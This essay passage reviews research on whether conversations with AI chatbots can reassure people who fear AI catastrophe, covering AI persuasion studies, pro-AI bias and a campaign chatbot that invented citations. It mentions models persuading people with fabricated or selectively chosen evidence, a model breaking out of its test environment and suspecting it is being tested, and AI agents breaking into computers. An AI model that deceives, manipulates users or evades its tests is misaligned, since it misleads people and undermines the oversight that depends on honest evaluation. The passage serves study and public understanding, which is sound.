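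Pessimists can be motivated too. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes research that identified two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt. People with constructive hope agreed that "humanity will rise to the occasion", while those with false hope thought nature would take care of the problem. People with constructive doubt thought that most others were unwilling to act, while those with fatalistic doubt thought humans couldn't affect global warming at all. People with constructive hope or constructive doubt were more willing to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, while those with false hope or fatalistic doubt were less willing.

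Whether people act may depend more on whether they think their actions matter than on how hopeful they are. An optimist who trusts nature to fix the climate and a pessimist who thinks nothing can be done both believe that human action makes no difference. The same can happen with AI. Someone who is sure that a computer can only do what it is told has no reason to write to a senator, and neither does someone who is sure that superintelligence will kill everyone whatever governments do. Marc has a reason to write because he thinks politicians are slow but respond to pressure.

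### Three hopeful messages about AI

"It will be fine", "it can be fine if we act" and "others are handling it" are all hopeful, but they give people different things to believe. The differences are easiest to see by splitting p(doom) into two cases, where *a* is the chance that enough people act to reduce the danger:

p(doom) = a × (risk if they act) + (1 − a) × (risk if they don't)

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that enough people will act, and that the risk is 5% if they do and 25% if they don't. Her p(doom) is 15% (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25), and she thinks action would lower the risk by 20 percentage points.

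"It will be fine" means that the risk is low whether or not people act. If the message persuades her that the risk is 1% with action and 3% without, her p(doom) falls to 2%, and she now thinks action would lower the risk by only 2 percentage points. She then has much less reason to campaign, which is sensible if the message is true and dangerous if it isn't. If the message gives her no reason to believe it, her p(doom) probably won't change, and the medical research suggests that any relief may soon wear off.

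The message "it can be fine if we act" may not change someone's p(doom). Suppose Dana had started out as a fatalist who thought the risk was 15% whatever people did. The message might persuade her that the risk is 5% if people act and 25% if they don't. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her p(doom) is still 15%, but she now has a reason to act. She may feel less hopeless, though the studies of activists suggest that she won't necessarily worry less. She may even feel worse if she blames herself for not doing enough.

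Goldwert's results suggest that this message is the most likely of the three to increase action, provided people believe it. The climate version credited a campaign group, the Sunrise Movement, with helping to advance a major American climate law. Campaigners against AI catastrophe have fewer such successes to cite, and without a convincing example, Dana would have to take it on trust that collective action works.

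Hearing that others are handling the problem raises a person's estimate of the chance that enough people will act. If Dana's estimate goes from 50% to 80%, her p(doom) falls from 15% to 9% (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25). She still thinks action lowers the risk by 20 points, but she may decide that her help isn't needed. The evidence on this message is mixed. Hornsey and Fielding's optimistic message about progress already made reduced motivation compared with bad news. Roniger's hopeful article about efforts to reduce the risk left support for regulation at least as high as the fearful one did. It may be safer to tell people that researchers are working on a problem than that they have nearly solved it, because the first implies that more help could be useful.

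The table gives the most likely effects of the three messages on someone already worried. These are predictions from research on the general public and on other fears, because nobody appears to have compared the messages in a worried audience.

| Message | Distress | p(doom) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will be fine" | Falls, perhaps only briefly | Falls if the message gives convincing reasons | Falls among people who were acting |
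| "It can be fine if we act" | Less hopelessness, but worry may remain | Little change | Rises if people believe the action works |
| "Others are handling it" | Falls while people trust those others | Falls | Uncertain, but support for drastic steps probably falls |

How much a loss of motivation matters depends on what the person was already doing. Dana avoids the news and belongs to no campaign, so if a message helps her sleep but makes her less inclined to protest, no campaign loses her help. Marc gives speeches and writes to his senator, and the same message could persuade him to stop. But if fear had already driven him to quit, reassurance might bring him back.

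## Conversations with AI systems as a source of reassurance

A writer has to guess what frightens the reader. Suppose Dana reads an article saying that AI will spread through the economy slowly, so society will have decades to adapt. She is afraid because AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers, which the article doesn't mention. If she tells a chatbot this, its reply will be about the break-ins, and she can have that conversation at three in the morning, when the people she might otherwise talk to are asleep.

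Researchers have tested conversations with AI systems about conspiracy theories and political opinions. The participants were members of the general public and weren't chosen for being worried about AI.

### Eight minutes about a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiments, which involved 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory in their own words and gave the evidence that convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who gave less than 50.

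The researchers then randomly assigned people to discuss either their theory or a neutral topic with the model. For the theory discussions, they gave the model each person's reasons in advance and instructed it to talk that person out of the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, participants rated the same statement again.

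In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% among the others. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3% respectively. The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and detected no return towards the original belief. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

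A fall of a fifth would take Dana's p(doom) from 15% to 12%, but these experiments didn't measure whether people felt any calmer.

### Which part of the conversation matters

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026, *Just the Facts*) tested why the conversations work by removing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, it told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of the model's replies or presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference.

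This fits the medical research on explanation and comfort, but the model used warmth to win an argument rather than to soothe someone.

Most of the effect remained without the back-and-forth. In the second experiment, some people received a single message that responded to their stated reasons, with no chance to reply. This message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. A letter from a well-informed friend who had listened carefully might therefore do nearly as well. None of the versions gave people the facts without responding to their reasons, so the experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from answering those reasons.

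Political research offers partial evidence. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than fixed messages, depending on the model. Tailoring replies to a person's demographics and general attitudes added little. Knowing a person's specific worry is probably much more useful than knowing their age or job.

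### Why a forecast is harder to correct

Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked may point out that the flag seems to wave even though there is no wind on the moon. A chatbot can give an explanation that anyone can check: a rod held the flag out, and it moved because the astronauts were twisting the pole.

Dana may fear AI because the companies building it admit they don't know how to control a superintelligence. That is true, so a chatbot can't refute it with facts. It could tell her that some researchers expect the problem to be solvable and that weaker systems may reveal their faults early. An honest answer would also explain why other researchers disagree. She might understand the question better and still have the same p(doom).

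A conversation can still correct a factual mistake behind a fear. If Dana had read that an AI was already running a country's missiles, learning that the story was invented should lower her estimate. Many worried people have read a lot about the subject, so they have fewer such mistakes to correct. In *Just the Facts*, the conversations had less effect on people who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak, as many people with a high p(doom) do. Having heard many counterarguments made no detectable difference by itself.

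Contested opinions also shifted in the British study, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. But in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated with a language model reported almost no change of opinion, and *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people tended to stick to their first opinions even after hearing repeated arguments from an AI.

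Even a large shift would be hard to interpret. If a conversation lowers someone's p(doom) from 15% to 5%, we know only that it was persuasive, because nobody knows which number is closer to the truth. By contrast, we know people have become more accurate when their belief in a faked moon landing falls.

### Persuasion in both directions

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI move people only toward the truth. If they did, a change of mind would be some evidence about which side was right. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100, for the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

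| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. People rated the model that promoted a theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. But very large changes were more common when the model argued against a theory. With safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7% when the model argued for the theory.

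Telling the model to be accurate made it much less able to mislead people but hardly affected its ability to correct them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory once it began presenting accurate information. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. It could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

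The same could happen with reassurance about AI. A chatbot could truthfully tell Dana that Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of its test environment far less often than an earlier model. If it left out that the new model often suspects it is being tested, she would be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

Instructing a model to be accurate should also help less with forecasts than with conspiracy theories. The instruction worked for conspiracy theories partly because they were mostly false, so there was little accurate evidence for them. A model arguing either side about AI catastrophe has plenty of accurate facts to use.

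Developers can build some protection into their models. In a fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it and lowered belief by 14 points. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance usually can't tell what instructions it has received or whether it would resist instructions like these.

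### More claims than anyone can check

Marc might not do as well as a chatbot even if he prepared. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The people included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had time to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, which was 4.6 points less than AI did.

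Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the quantity of information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters coached to beat it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The limits slowed the replies as well as shortening them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, but both results are consistent with the researchers' explanation.

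The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up, since the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

A chatbot may reassure Dana with 37 claims in 15 minutes, and she is unlikely to notice which ones are wrong. She would do better to ask for the most important reason to be less worried and then check it.

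When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is a much larger loss than the conspiracy experiments found after two months. The longer gap may explain the difference, or people may keep hearing arguments about policy that move them back toward their earlier views. People who fear AI keep hearing news about it, so the policy result is probably the better guide to how long reassurance would last for them.

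### How optimistic language models are about AI

A chatbot may lean towards a positive view of AI even when nobody has told it to persuade anyone. For *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) gave seven language models and three groups of people the same 39 questions about human-level AI, such as how exciting, safe and useful it would be. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most positive, the models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97. The models' scores ranged from 3.32 for Google's Bard to 4.12 for GPT-4.

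The study appeared in a journal in 2026, and *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reported it as news about today's assistants. But the researchers tested the models around New Year 2024, and those models are now long out of date. The human groups were small, with 337 people in total, mostly from Serbia. The questions also covered attitudes to human-level AI in general, so a model could score highly by predicting medical advances even if it also rated a catastrophe as fairly likely.

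Newer models do not give especially optimistic estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. The researchers' mean was 16% because some gave very high numbers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest.

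The models' answers also varied far less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' ranged from 0% to 70%. If Dana asked ten chatbots, she would probably get ten answers near 10% and might conclude that the question was fairly settled. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgements. The models were trained on much of the same writing, including surveys of experts.

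Models can favour AI in other ways. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models to estimate salaries and found that changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%. The study doesn't concern catastrophe, but it shows that a bias towards AI can appear in answers where a user wouldn't think to look for it.

### Should a worried person trust an AI company's product?

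A chatbot that reassures people about AI belongs to a company that profits when people feel comfortable with AI. Bojić and colleagues suggest that owners could steer their models' opinions to suit themselves. They also suggest that the optimism they found may come from training text that is mostly positive about technology. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, though models trained only to keep customers calm would probably not give a median answer of 10%.

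Companies can change how a chatbot responds. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Subtler steering would be harder to notice, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested it on 3,160 American voters. They built a chatbot, and for eight weeks one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. They chose universal basic income partly because AI companies have an interest in it.

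The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation (0.36). Four in ten people in the hidden campaign never came across the subject, and those who did usually saw only a sentence or two. They were slightly more likely than other users to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

This is good news for the general public but less so for someone like Dana. Most people rarely ask a chatbot about politics, so a company has few chances to influence them. Dana brings up AI catastrophe herself, perhaps every night, and wants a long answer. Her conversations are much more like the open ones, in which AI was persuasive.

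Dana may also be too passive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They seemed to assume that an AI's position was fixed, so there was no point in trying to change it. But objecting is also a way to test an answer, so if Dana thinks "but what about the break-ins?" and doesn't type it, she loses the main advantage a chatbot has over an article.

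Distrust can weaken the effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased against people's political side made it 28% less effective at correcting their beliefs. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that language models can be told to persuade and may be selective in the information they present. Among 3,208 Americans, the warning cut belief change by about half. In *Just the Facts*, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a drop of about half.

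A warning of this kind would protect Dana from false reassurance, but it could also lead her to dismiss a sound reason to worry less, because it doesn't help people tell good arguments from bad ones. The conspiracy experiments also don't show that she can ignore the conflict of interest. The conversations worked well even on people with little trust in AI, but an AI company has no obvious stake in whether the moon landings were real.

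Someone who fears advanced AI can most safely use a chatbot for things she can check. It can explain an argument she didn't follow, find the original report behind a frightening headline, or give the best objections to its last answer. She shouldn't give much weight to its overall verdict on whether AI will turn out well, because she can't see how the company's training choices affected it. She should also notice if she is asking the same question every night, since that can prolong the cycle of doubt and relief.

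### A chatbot that argues for the danger

Campaigners who believe AI is likely to kill everyone have built a chatbot that responds to visitors' reasons for not being worried. Its developers gave it long instructions on why the problem is hard, so it uses the same method as the conspiracy experiments, but to raise people's p(doom) rather than lower it. They considered about a third of its replies basically perfect.

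One critic found that the chatbot had attributed a figure of 69% and a quotation to a paper that contained neither. The links it gave didn't work. A developer replied that a note on the page warns about invented links, that the chatbot's fabrications don't favour the position it argues for, and that most conversations are about arguments rather than surveys. This defence is weak if people can't tell true claims from false ones, as Hackenburg and colleagues found.

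The evidence that it changes minds is also limited. Users can rate from 0 to 10 how much it changed their minds, but few may do so, and those who do may not be typical. Some gave a 0 because they already agreed with it.

Another reader asked whether the same method would work for a false belief, such as that vaccines are dangerous. The developer thought the method depended on the belief being true, but also feared that someone could rewrite the instructions to argue for anything, and so shared them only with trusted organisations. The experiments with 3,996 people support that fear more than they support the idea that the method depends on truth. This chatbot leaves out the reasons not to worry, so Dana should distrust it if she would distrust a company's chatbot for leaving out the reasons to worry.

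### No trial on fear of AI catastrophe

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether conversations with an AI raise or lower people's fear of an AI catastrophe. The closest example is the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares reported, where two people talked on a stage and there was no control group.

Researchers could easily adapt the conspiracy experiments. They could ask people who fear advanced AI for their main reason for worrying, then randomly assign them to a chatbot conversation about that reason, a general article containing the same facts, or a chatbot conversation about something else. Comparing the first two groups would show whether answering a person's own reason adds anything. They would also have to measure distress and record how often people went back to a chatbot with the same question in the following weeks.

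The method's correction step would not carry over to p(doom). After a model had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. If a model had raised someone's p(doom) to 40% or lowered it to 1%, researchers could correct its factual errors, but they couldn't tell the person the right number.
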